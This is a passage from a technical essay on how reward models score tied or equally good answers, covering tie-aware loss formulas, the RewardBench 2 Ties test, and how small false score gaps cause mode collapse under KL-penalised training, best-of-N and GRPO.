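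Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring answer labeled as the winner, made the trained models worse at both tasks. This supports the common practice of discarding close pairs, a practice Chen and colleagues also found in Meta's account of training Llama 3. Adding the same pairs with either tie formula did not make the models worse, and they reached similar performance while staying closer to the reference model.

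Their most relevant result for reward models concerns the gaps on new translation pairs. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, at the setting that let the policy move furthest from the reference model, the gaps on tied pairs had a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 13.2, so the model usually gave one of two nearly equal translations a probability close to 100% of being preferred. After training with ties and the Rao-Kupper formula, the mean was 0.0 and the standard deviation 1.3. Leaving ties out of the training data therefore avoids arbitrary winners, but it doesn't train the model to give tied answers similar scores.

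Chen and colleagues also used the gaps to classify new pairs as wins or ties. The Rao-Kupper version got 71.7% of the ties right, compared with 33.1% for ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs, but its accuracy on clear pairs was lower, at 74.5% compared with 87.1%.

This result depends on the tie labels. Without them, the Rao-Kupper formula only requires each winner to lead by a margin, and at a gap of 0 it pushes two answers apart with a slope of 0.75 instead of 0.5. Margins can be useful when preferences differ in strength. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger, then using the weaker preference's score gap as the minimum for the stronger one. They found that getting more weak preferences right at the expense of strong ones could make the trained model's answers worse.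 Forcing a winner in every close pair may therefore be a poor use of training, even when one answer is better.

These tied translations are nearly equal on BLEURT's single scale, like two paraphrases of A. The experiments are good evidence that the formulas work for such ties. They can't test pairs like A and B, which can't be ranked, because any two translations can be ranked or tied when each is scored with one number.

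### Ties reported by people

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later collected human labels for video generation in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. Professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of videos, choosing a winner or a tie on visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matched its prompt. A Bradley-Terry model often left a sizeable gap between the scores of tied videos. The Rao-Kupper formula with ν = 5 brought the gaps on tied pairs close to zero and kept large gaps where annotators had chosen a winner. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same formula and the same value of ν.

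Annotators who judge three qualities separately don't have to weigh smooth motion against a sharp picture, so they have one less reason to be unable to rank two videos. Their ties may therefore be closer to exact equality than ties on overall quality would be. The formula would cluster ties near zero whether annotators found the videos equal or couldn't rank them, so its success doesn't show which kind of tie they reported.

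A developer can also create false ties. In *SoliReward* (2025), another video project, annotators label videos one at a time for faults such as deformed bodies. Two videos that both fail may not be equally bad. Adding 150,000 such pairs as ties lowered the reward model's accuracy, and the videos produced after training scored worse on how realistic their people looked. The loss formula also differed in this comparison, so the extra pairs may not explain the whole difference.

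### Why richer features don't remove the conflict

A reward model scores an answer from features its network computes, such as tone or clarity. Better features would not by themselves resolve the conflict between A, A+ and B. Dong and colleagues measure excess loss, the amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor that knows every vote share. They prove that it is exactly the sum of an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The embedding loss comes from answers that the features fail to distinguish. The agreement cost comes from vote shares that no single score per answer can reproduce, even when answers with the same features are treated as one.

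With the vote shares from the eulogy example, the averages over the three comparisons are as follows.

| What the features can tell apart | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B from the others, but not A from A+ | 0.166 | 0 | 0.166 |
| A+ from the others, but not A from B | 0.079 | 0 | 0.079 |
| All three openings | 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

If the model's features miss the repaired phrase, the model can't tell the repaired opening from the original. That leaves only two openings it can distinguish, and the gap between two scores can always fit one vote share. Once the features separate all three openings, no set of scores can match all the vote shares, and neither a larger network nor more votes can reduce the resulting error.

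Dong and colleagues go further and argue that features can be too rich, and that the total is lowest at an intermediate level of richness. The eulogy figures don't support this, since the total falls at each step. In general, if richer features include everything in the coarser ones, the network can give the additions no weight and produce the same scores as before, so the lowest achievable total can't rise.

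Their theorem gets a different result because it covers only reward models that never predict a stronger preference on any pair than the votes show. They call this condition mild, but it excludes the best fit to the eulogies. With this condition, A and B must have equal scores and A+ can score at most 0.20 higher. This raises the total for the richest features to 0.136, which is worse than the 0.079 for features that don't distinguish A from B.

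In the experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the features became richer. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of richness. Where the richer features contained the coarser ones, as in the synthetic data, the higher totals beyond that level probably reflect how the scores were fitted. A large agreement cost therefore gives a developer little reason to make the features coarser, and is better evidence that representing the votes takes more than one number per answer.

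## Testing whether a reward model scores equally good answers alike

To test whether a reward model scores equally good answers alike, a developer has to run it on new answers whose relative quality is already known and compare their scores. A low training loss doesn't show this, because the loss covers only the pairs that annotators compared, and developers often leave ties out of the data.

The easiest test uses paraphrases. The developer rewrites an answer without changing its content, scores both versions and repeats this for many prompts. Any sizeable gap between the two scores is an error. Malik and colleagues mention reWordBench, a benchmark that applies typos and paraphrases to existing test items, and describe the brittleness it revealed in reward models as surprising. The typical gap between paraphrases also helps developers interpret other tests. If two wordings of the warm eulogy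 opening usually differ by 0.8 points, a gap of 0.8 between the warm opening and the wry one may come from wording rather than a preference for either tone.

### The Ties part of RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 goes further by including equally good answers that differ in content. Malik and colleagues wrote the 102 prompts in its Ties section, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", with some help from AI models. Each has several right answers and several wrong ones. Some have more than 20 answers, according to the project's documentation as copied on Ecosyste.ms. In the rest of the benchmark, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes if it scores the right one highest.

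The Ties part checks two things:

- Every right answer should score higher than every wrong answer.
- The margin between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers.

The table applies both checks to two invented reward models. It measures the margin from the lowest-scoring right answer to the highest-scoring wrong one.

| | First model | Second model |
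|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Green | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Violet | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Pink (wrong) | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Spread among right answers | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Margin between right and wrong | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The first model passes both checks, but the second passes only the first, because it scores red and violet much further apart than violet and pink. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its scores predict that 96% of annotators would prefer "red" to "violet", though both are correct, and only 69% would prefer "violet" to "pink". The Wimbledon scores that Viswanathan and colleagues reported would fail even the first check, since a player who won nothing scored above one of the champions.

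The benchmark combines the two checks in a weighted score, but the paper doesn't state the weights. So a Ties score of 81 doesn't mean the model passed 81% of prompts.

The second check compares the margin with the spread, so a model can pass it even if its spread is large. If the second model gave pink and brown 10 points less, its margin would be 10.8 and it would pass both checks, while still predicting a 96% preference for red over violet. Malik and colleagues want the margin to exceed the spread so that training pushes harder toward correct answers than toward less variety among them. That is sensible while the policy still makes mistakes. Once it stops answering "pink", every answer in a batch is correct, and training acts only on the spread. A developer who cares about false preferences should look at the spread as well as the Ties score.

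### How reward models score on Ties

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model had the best overall result of any reward model in the 2025 comparison, but its Ties score of 81.2 was tenth among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list. A language-model judge had the highest Ties score on that list, 90.6, and the best model that isn't a judge scored 88.9. Another judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had the lowest score, 67.2.

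Judges asked to rate each answer from 1 to 10 often give several answers the same rating, so the spread among right answers can easily be zero. This is an advantage when the answers are equally good, as with colors of the rainbow, but on such a coarse scale a flawed eulogy and its repaired version could also get the same rating.

To see what affects these scores, Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, starting from different language models and using two collections of preference data. The Tulu collection has 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table gives their Ties scores.

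| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after fine-tuning on examples | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 49.1 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

Combining the collections raised scores for every starting model, by at least 25 points for Qwen. The choice of starting model mattered about as much. With both collections, a reward model built on the larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 88.3, while one built on the 8B Llama before any instruction training scored 54.1. None of these models trained on tie labels, so some starting models probably already represent "red" and "green" as equally good answers.

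Differences of a few points mean little on a test of this size. If the score behaved like a simple share of 102 prompts, a result of 80 would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The table also shows the best run from several training settings for each combination, so luck may have contributed to the large jump for Qwen.

Training settings can also matter a good deal. With Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data and a low learning rate, training for three passes over the data instead of one raised the Ties score from 45.5 to 50.2. With a learning rate 20 times higher, the same change lowered the score from 40.3 to 31.1. This drop would fit the earlier point that a network can learn individual votes from incidental wording, which creates arbitrary gaps between equal answers. But the overall benchmark score also fell, so the drop wasn't specific to ties.

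Written criteria, or rubrics, may help judges. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that rubrics raised the Ties result of a judge built on Qwen3-32B from 56.86% to 82.35%, by far its largest gain on any part of the benchmark. The paper attributes this to rubrics resolving ambiguous cases where the judge had struggled to be decisive. That explanation is odd, because the Ties part penalises a judge for being decisive between right answers. The two percentages equal 58 and 84 out of 102, so *Auto-Rubric* may have marked each prompt only as passed or failed. If so, its results aren't comparable with the weighted scores above.

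Other researchers leave out the Ties part of RewardBench 2. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops it because it doesn't fit an evaluation in which a judge picks the best of four answers. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) drops it for a similar reason, and on the remaining prompts it counts a judge as wrong whenever the right answer ties with another for the top rating. That rule is reasonable when one answer is best, but a developer who uses it to improve a judge rewards finer distinctions without checking whether the judge also rates equally good answers differently. Readers comparing RewardBench 2 averages need to know whether each one includes Ties.

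### Hard pairs that benchmarks avoid

The Ties part of the benchmark can test exact equality, but it has no examples like the two eulogy openings, and the other parts exclude such cases by design.

In the part on following precise instructions, for example, a prompt might ask for an answer without the letter u. One answer might be excellent but contain a u, while another is poor but obeys the rule. Malik and colleagues write that it isn't clear in advance which is better. They avoid the problem by taking all four answers to a prompt from the same language model, so the answers should be of similar quality apart from the rule. For the safety part, they removed categories of request on which developers disagree about the right behavior. These choices make the benchmark's results easier to defend, but they also mean that a reward model can rank first on it without scoring any pair that careful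 people find hard to rank.

One of their experiments doesn't require labels for which answers are right. They took 977 prompts, each with answers from eight language models, and compared how different reward models ranked the same answers. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers somewhat higher than reward models built on Llama or Qwen did, and reward models built on the other families also favored their own family's answers. This preference persisted when they compared only reward models trained on the same data. If the answers have a correct ranking, at least some of these reward models have it wrong, and if the answers are equally good, the preference is false and depends on which network the developer started from. The effect is slight, but it can decide which of two nearly equal answers scores higher.

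### Human ratings of open-ended answers

Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so testing a reward model on them takes many human judgments. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models using such judgments, collected for Infinity-Chat, a dataset of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. More than half of the requests ask for creative content.

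For that experiment, the researchers chose 50 prompts and 15 answers to each. Twenty-five people rated every answer from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings. The researchers also formed 10 pairs of answers per prompt and had 25 people compare each pair, giving another 12,500 judgments. The comparison scale ran from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better". Its middle option combined answers that are similar with answers that are hard to rank, the two cases that matter most for the eulogies.

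They then scored the same answers with six reward models that ranked near the top of the original RewardBench. Over all 750 answers, the correlation between the reward models' scores and the average human ratings was 0.330. The paper labels these Spearman correlations, which compare rank orders, in its tables but Pearson correlations in its text. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, had a slightly higher correlation with the human ratings, at 0.361.

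The low correlation is less serious than it looks because the 750 answers are spread across 50 prompts, and scores on different prompts needn't be comparable. A reward model could rank the answers to each prompt perfectly and still give scores that correlate poorly with human ratings across prompts.

Jiang and colleagues put more weight on their finding that correlations were lower within subsets of answers that people had rated similarly. They take this as evidence that reward models are poorly calibrated on answers of comparable quality, because the models give such answers diverging scores.

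But correlation falls whenever the range of quality narrows. In a set of exactly equal answers, the human averages would differ only by chance, and even a perfect reward model would show no correlation with them. For a simple model of the effect, suppose that each score is the answer's quality plus an independent error. Then

correlation = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of quality and e is the standard deviation of the error. If s is 1, a correlation of 0.33 means that e is about 2.86. Now keep only the middle 40% of answers. If quality follows a bell curve, s drops to about 0.30, and the correlation drops to 0.10 although the reward model's errors are the same size as before.

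The next table compares this prediction with the results for reward models in the paper's appendix. The researchers selected similar answers with several methods, some searching the whole pool and others searching within each prompt.

| Share of answers kept | Predicted from narrowing alone | Reported, selected from the whole pool | Reported, selected within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
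| 80% | 0.23 | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.18 to 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.31 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.28 to 0.33 |

Selecting answers from the whole pool caused about as large a drop as narrowing the range of ratings would cause by itself. Selecting within each prompt caused hardly any drop, probably because answers to different prompts still had very different ratings. Much of the original 0.33 seems to have come from differences between prompts, which a reward model doesn't need to get right.

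So the drop isn't evidence that reward models have false preferences among equally good answers, though they may well have them. If the errors varied among answers to the same prompt, an error nearly three times as large as the variation in quality would imply large score gaps between equally good answers. But we can't tell from the correlations whether the errors vary in this way.

A better measure would use the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and Infinity-Chat already has the data for it. A developer could take all the pairs for which a reward model's gap is close to 3, meaning that the model predicts a 95% preference for the higher-scored answer, and check how people voted. If there were 40 such pairs with 25 votes on each, the higher-scored answers' average vote share would have a margin of error of about 3 points. An average of 60% would mean that the reward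 model predicts much stronger preferences than people have. The developer could also check how large the gaps are on pairs where people split almost evenly.

Jiang and colleagues report a second drop, on answers about which people disagreed. They ranked answers by entropy, which is high when the 25 ratings are spread evenly over the scale. The correlation for reward models was 0.292 on the 120 most disputed answers, 0.175 on the top 60, and −0.073 on the top 30. With answers ranked instead by the share of people outside the majority, the correlation did not drop; it was 0.363 on the top 120 and 0.378 on the top 30. A correlation calculated from 30 answers has a margin of error of roughly 0.35, so results from the smallest subsets are weak evidence. The range of average ratings narrows here as well. An answer with an average close to 5 can't be very disputed, because nearly everyone must have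 given it a 5, so disputed answers cluster toward the middle of the scale.

### Reward gaps on ties and disputes

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already measured gaps directly, using two datasets that kept each annotator's judgment. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who could call one answer slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5.

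A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless all the judgments were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, one annotator significantly preferred one answer and another significantly preferred the other. Random choices by undecided annotators are a poor explanation for these pairs, since an undecided annotator would be more likely to report a tie or a slight preference. But indecision can't be ruled out for the milder disagreements, because nobody asked the same annotators twice.

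The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Matters of taste, such as two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", accounted for 14% and 22%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts, and a large difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the annotators to disagree.

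They then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, one version using only the majority's choice and another using every annotator's vote. The table shows the average probability that a reward model gave to whichever answer it scored higher. On a tied pair, this should be 50%. The last row is for a larger published model.

| Reward model | Test data | Annotators agreed on a winner | Most annotators reported a tie |
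|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority choices | MultiPref | 79% | 66% |
| Trained on every vote | MultiPref | 67% | 58% |
| Trained on majority choices | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% |
| Trained on every vote | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | MultiPref | 84% | 76% |

This is much better evidence of false preferences than the correlations are. On average, the Skywork model predicted a 76% preference on pairs that most annotators called ties, not far below its average on clear pairs. Training on every vote brought the tied pairs closer to 50%, but on MultiPref it also weakened the predictions for clear pairs. The annotators' ties may include pairs they found hard to rank, so the last column isn't purely a test of exact equality.

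A reward model trained to predict ratings on HelpSteer2's five-point scale also scored answers differently when annotators disagreed about which was better. The average gap between the two scores was 1.22 on these disputed pairs, compared with 0.86 on ties and 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed. Where annotators had strong and opposite preferences, the average gap was 1.34, which is closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

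When annotators disagree about which of two answers is better, some gap between the scores is still correct. If three of four annotators prefer the same answer, for example, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of 1.1. But gaps should be smaller on disputed pairs than on agreed ones, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap could identify disputed pairs. They measured the chance that a random disputed pair is ranked as more doubtful than a random agreed pair, which is 0.5 for guessing. Reward models that output one number per answer scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer reached at most 0.65.

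No reward model could score 1 on this test, because so few annotators judged each pair. If 80% of people prefer one answer, four annotators will all choose it about 41% of the time, and the pair will be counted as one people agree on. Scores below 0.5 need another explanation, probably that people disagree most sharply about answers that differ in obvious ways, as with the two necklace answers, and that reward models respond strongly to obvious differences.

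Language-model judges also had trouble distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref, a judge allowed to declare ties picked a winner for 73.1% of the agreed pairs and 73.8% of the disputed ones. It declared ties more often on the pairs that most annotators had tied, picking a winner for only 42.6% of them.

### Testing with repaired answers

Ties prompts and paraphrases can reveal errors in how a reward model scores exactly equal answers, and datasets with several votes per pair can reveal errors on pairs that annotators disagree about. Neither method tests how the model scores incommensurable answers. That test needs a third answer, and the annotator protocol described earlier would supply sets like A, A+ and B.

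No reward model that gives each answer one number can pass such a test, because B's score must differ from A's or A+'s by at least half the gap between those two. The test is still useful for measuring how far a given model exceeds this minimum. The table compares three invented models.

| | A | A+ | B | Gap for the repair | Largest false gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
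| Second model | 0 | 1.2 | −3.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Third model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first model does as well as one number allows. The second has a false gap seven times the minimum and predicts that 98.5% of readers would prefer A+ to B. The third has no false gaps, but only because it does not detect the repair. It would have looked like the best model if the developer had checked only the gap between A and B. The developer therefore has to report both columns, and the gap for the repair should match how often readers prefer A+ to A.

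The direction of the false gaps matters as well as their size. Suppose the developer runs the test on 200 prompts for which readers find a warm answer and a wry one equally acceptable. If the reward model favors the warm answer on about 100 of them, its errors may largely cancel out during training. If it favors the warm answer on 180, training will consistently push the policy toward warm answers, even if each gap is small.

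## What near-equal scores do to the model trained on them

A false gap between scores moves the policy by an amount that depends on the gap's size relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For the usual penalty, an exact formula gives the policy that perfect training would produce.

### The odds after training

Suppose the policy can write only A or B. The reference model writes A with probability p₀, and the policy being trained writes it with probability p. The penalty is a strength, β, multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Training tries to maximise

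p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B) − β × [p ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))]

At the maximum, the slope with respect to p is zero:

r(A) − r(B) − β × [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))] = 0

Rearranging this gives

p / (1 − p) = [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

So the trained policy's odds of writing A rather than B equal the reference model's odds times exp(gap / β). This holds for any two answers, however many the policy can write. The table shows four cases with a penalty strength of β = 0.1.

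| Reference split between A and B | Reward gap | Odds of A multiplied by | Split after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0 | 1 | 80/20 |
| 50/50 | 0.05 in A's favor | 1.65 | 62/38 |
| 50/50 | 0.5 in A's favor | 148 | 99.3/0.7 |
| 80/20 | 0.14 in B's favor | 0.25 | 50/50 |

If two answers get exactly the same score, the trained model keeps the reference model's split between them, so a developer who wants an even split has to give the rarer answer a bonus. The bonus is β times the natural logarithm of the reference odds. With β = 0.1 and odds of 4 to 1, it is 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14.

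Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 predicts that 62% of annotators would prefer A, but the policy writes A 99.3% of the time. If the penalty strength were 1 and the reference model wrote A and B equally often, the policy would write A as often as the formula predicts annotators would choose it. A strength of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power. For tied pairs, the Skywork model predicted an average preference of 76%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.15. At a strength of 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds by about 100,000.

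The effect of a score gap depends only on its ratio to β, the strength of the KL penalty, so a β of 0.1 is weak if the reward model's scores are widely spread and strong if they are close together. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used strength. At that setting, if the reference model wrote two answers equally often, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

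In the repair test, the best reward model limited to one number per answer gave A a score of 0, B 0.6 and A+ 1.2. The table applies the same formula to these scores and shows each opening's share after training if the reference model writes all three equally often.

| Penalty strength | A+ | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | Almost none |
| 1 | 54% | 30% | 16% |

At the lower strength, training removes the clumsy opening (A) and nearly removes the wry one (B), although the reader doesn't think B is worse than A+. The higher strength keeps B but also keeps the clumsy phrase in about one eulogy in six. No strength removes A while leaving B as common as A+, because training treats both differences as gaps on the same scale.

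If a reward model wrongly scores warm answers above equally good wry ones on half the prompts, and does the reverse on the other half, the model trained on those scores can use both tones equally often overall but rarely vary its tone on any one prompt. With score gaps of 0.5, an ideally trained policy would answer a given prompt in the same tone 99.3% of the time. The effect would probably be smaller in a real network, which can't adjust to every prompt separately.

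### Best-of-N sampling and group normalisation

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers without changing the model, responds differently to small gaps. If every version of A has the same score and every version of B scores slightly less, B is selected only when all N answers are B. A gap of 0.001 therefore has the same effect as a gap of 5. When the scores are exactly equal and the developer breaks ties at random, the selected answers keep the reference model's split between A and B.

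Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, takes a batch of answers to one prompt, subtracts the batch's average score from each score, and divides the result by the standard deviation. If the scores are 1.00, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.02, the average is 1.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the normalised scores are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 normalise to the same values, so a difference of 0.02 affects training as much as the difference between a wrong answer and a right one. If all four scores are 1.00, every difference from the average is zero and the rewards have no effect on training.

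The next table compares the methods for an even reference split.

| Reward gap in A's favor | Share of A at the penalised optimum (strength 0.1) | Share of A with best-of-4 | Normalised scores in a batch of two A's and two B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | All 0 |
| 0.02 | 55% | 94% | A: 1, B: −1 |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 94% | A: 1, B: −1 |

Normalisation also weakens the penalty's protection. When a large batch contains only two different scores, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between them at least 2, whatever its original size. At a penalty strength of 0.1, a gap of 2 would multiply the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by nearly 500 million.

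Small gaps matter less in batches with a wider range of quality. If the four scores are 0, 1.00, 1.02 and 2.00, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and dividing by it turns the gap of 0.02 between the middle two into only 0.03. The problem is therefore worst when every answer in the batch is about equally good, which is common for open-ended prompts and becomes more common as training removes the bad answers. Best-of-N is also less sensitive in practice, because scores vary with wording as well as tone. A small gap between tones matters little if rewording an opening changes its score by more than that.

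### Collapse when the scores are exactly equal

"Mode collapse" is when a model gives one or a few answers nearly all the time, even when many would be acceptable. To study this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with various penalty strengths and random seeds. With the ordinary reward, the model ended up producing only one of the two numbers in all but one run. In most of the collapsed runs that number was 1, which the model was already more likely to produce before training.

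They then added a bonus for rarer correct answers, a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It is a general version of the 0.14 bonus for B. Many of the runs with this bonus produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format. This is good causal evidence that the reward affects variety, because the two sets of runs differed only in how the reward was calculated. But the task is tiny, and a program checks the answers rather than a reward model.

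The formula also doesn't fully explain the result. At the optimum, two answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had relative to each other in the reference model, so a model that began with a mild preference for 1 should have ended with the same mild preference. Runs that settled on 2 would be even harder to explain this way.

A simple calculation suggests that training may also favor whichever of two equally good answers the model already writes more often. In it, a policy has one adjustable number per answer and writes A 40% of the time, B 10%, and unusable text the rest. A and B earn 1 and unusable text earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5. Ordinary gradient training raises an answer's number in proportion to how often the policy writes it times how far its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for A and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for B. Without a penalty, by the time unusable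 text has fallen to 1%, A makes up about 97% of the usable answers, up from 80% at the start. If A and B start out equally common, luck in the early batches can put either one ahead.

Since the expected reward is an average, every mix of tied answers earns the same, and the model has no incentive from the reward to restore lost variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximising expected reward, and argues that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

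The penalty can be very weak at discouraging a policy from always writing the same answer. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that any policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β times the KL divergence between the two. If the optimum writes A 80% of the time and β is 0.1, a policy that always writes A falls short by 0.1 × ln(1/0.8), or about 0.02 points. A difference that small is easy to miss among the random variations of training.

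*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that the optimal policy gives some probability to every answer the reference model could write. However, a 99.3/0.7 split between two answers meets this condition, and few users would ever see the second answer.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) offers another explanation, that the policy settles on one peak because standard training measures the distance between the policy and its target in the direction known as reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues had already disputed this account. They point out that reverse KL picks one peak when the model is too rigid to match several, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match both, so the shape of the target matters more. Their argument seems right about the optimum, but it doesn't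 show that training with finite batches will reach it.

### Three causes of narrowing

Suppose a finished model nearly always opens eulogies warmly. Its reference model may already have done so, the reward model may wrongly score warm openings higher, or annotators may really prefer the more familiar opening. The table shows how to tell these causes apart, assuming A is the opening the reference model uses more often.

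| Cause | Annotators' choices between A and B | Reward gap | Effect on the reference split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed reference model | Even | 0 | Stays skewed |
| Spurious gap | Even | In either direction | Moves toward the higher-scoring answer, which may be the rarer one |
| Preference for the familiar | Favor A | In A's favor | Becomes more skewed |

The remedies also differ. Removing false gaps won't correct a skewed reference model. *SAGE* (2026), which studies training on problems with checkable answers, notes that because the reward multiplies the reference probabilities, valid lines of reasoning that are rare in the reference model stay rare even when they earn the reward. A more accurate reward model won't remove the annotators' preference for familiar answers, because it would reproduce that preference more faithfully.

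Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this last cause is pervasive. They suppose that an answer's reward is its true usefulness plus a typicality bonus, α times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives, for two equally useful answers,

odds after training = (reference odds)^(1 + α/β)

The typicality bonus always breaks ties in favor of the answer that was already more common. If α equals β, for example, the exponent is 2, and an 80/20 split becomes 94/6.

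To look for such a bonus, they took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The answers to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

Those estimates are strong evidence of a correlation, but equally correct answers aren't always equally good. A clearer or better organised answer may be more predictable and more helpful, so part of α may measure quality. Isolating a preference for familiar text would require annotators to compare answers that careful readers had already judged equally good in every other respect.

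The study's α of 0.57 is based on predictability per token (a word or piece of a word), but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens, the equivalent α in the formula is 0.0057. If that value carries over to the reward model's scale, the effect of typicality bias depends heavily on the penalty strength. At a strength of 0.1, an 80/20 split between A and B would become only 81/19, but at 0.001, A would become more than 10,000 times as common as B.

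As a remedy, the study proposes asking for several answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. Averaged over the models tested, this raised a diversity score from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes and from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems. Much of the gain came from asking for several answers at once, which even without the probabilities scored 58.8 for jokes and 18.3 for poems. These results show that finished models can still produce the alternatives, but they don't show which of the three causes made them rare, because a different prompt could bring them out in any of the three cases.

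*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) qualifies the broader claim that training makes models uniform. It finds that models can also be more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct either error. It accepts that preference training reduces variety, and adds that collecting more data might not remove typicality bias, because even a perfectly estimated reward could preserve it.

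*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a more extreme failure, in which models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls on prompts where every option should be equally likely. For some prompts, the model's internal scores implied odds of over a million to one. At a penalty strength of 0.1, a reward gap of 1.4 could produce such odds between options that started out equally likely, but other parts of training could produce them too. The paper links the failure to instruction training in general, so its results don't show whether preference rewards contribute.

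### A test with open-ended requests

Another experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues is closer to the eulogies. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on requests that people had sent to a chatbot, using a scalar reward model from the Skywork series. They compared the starting model with versions trained by GRPO, MARA and RLOO, a method related to GRPO. The table shows three measures of variety in the models' responses to new creative prompts.

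| Model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

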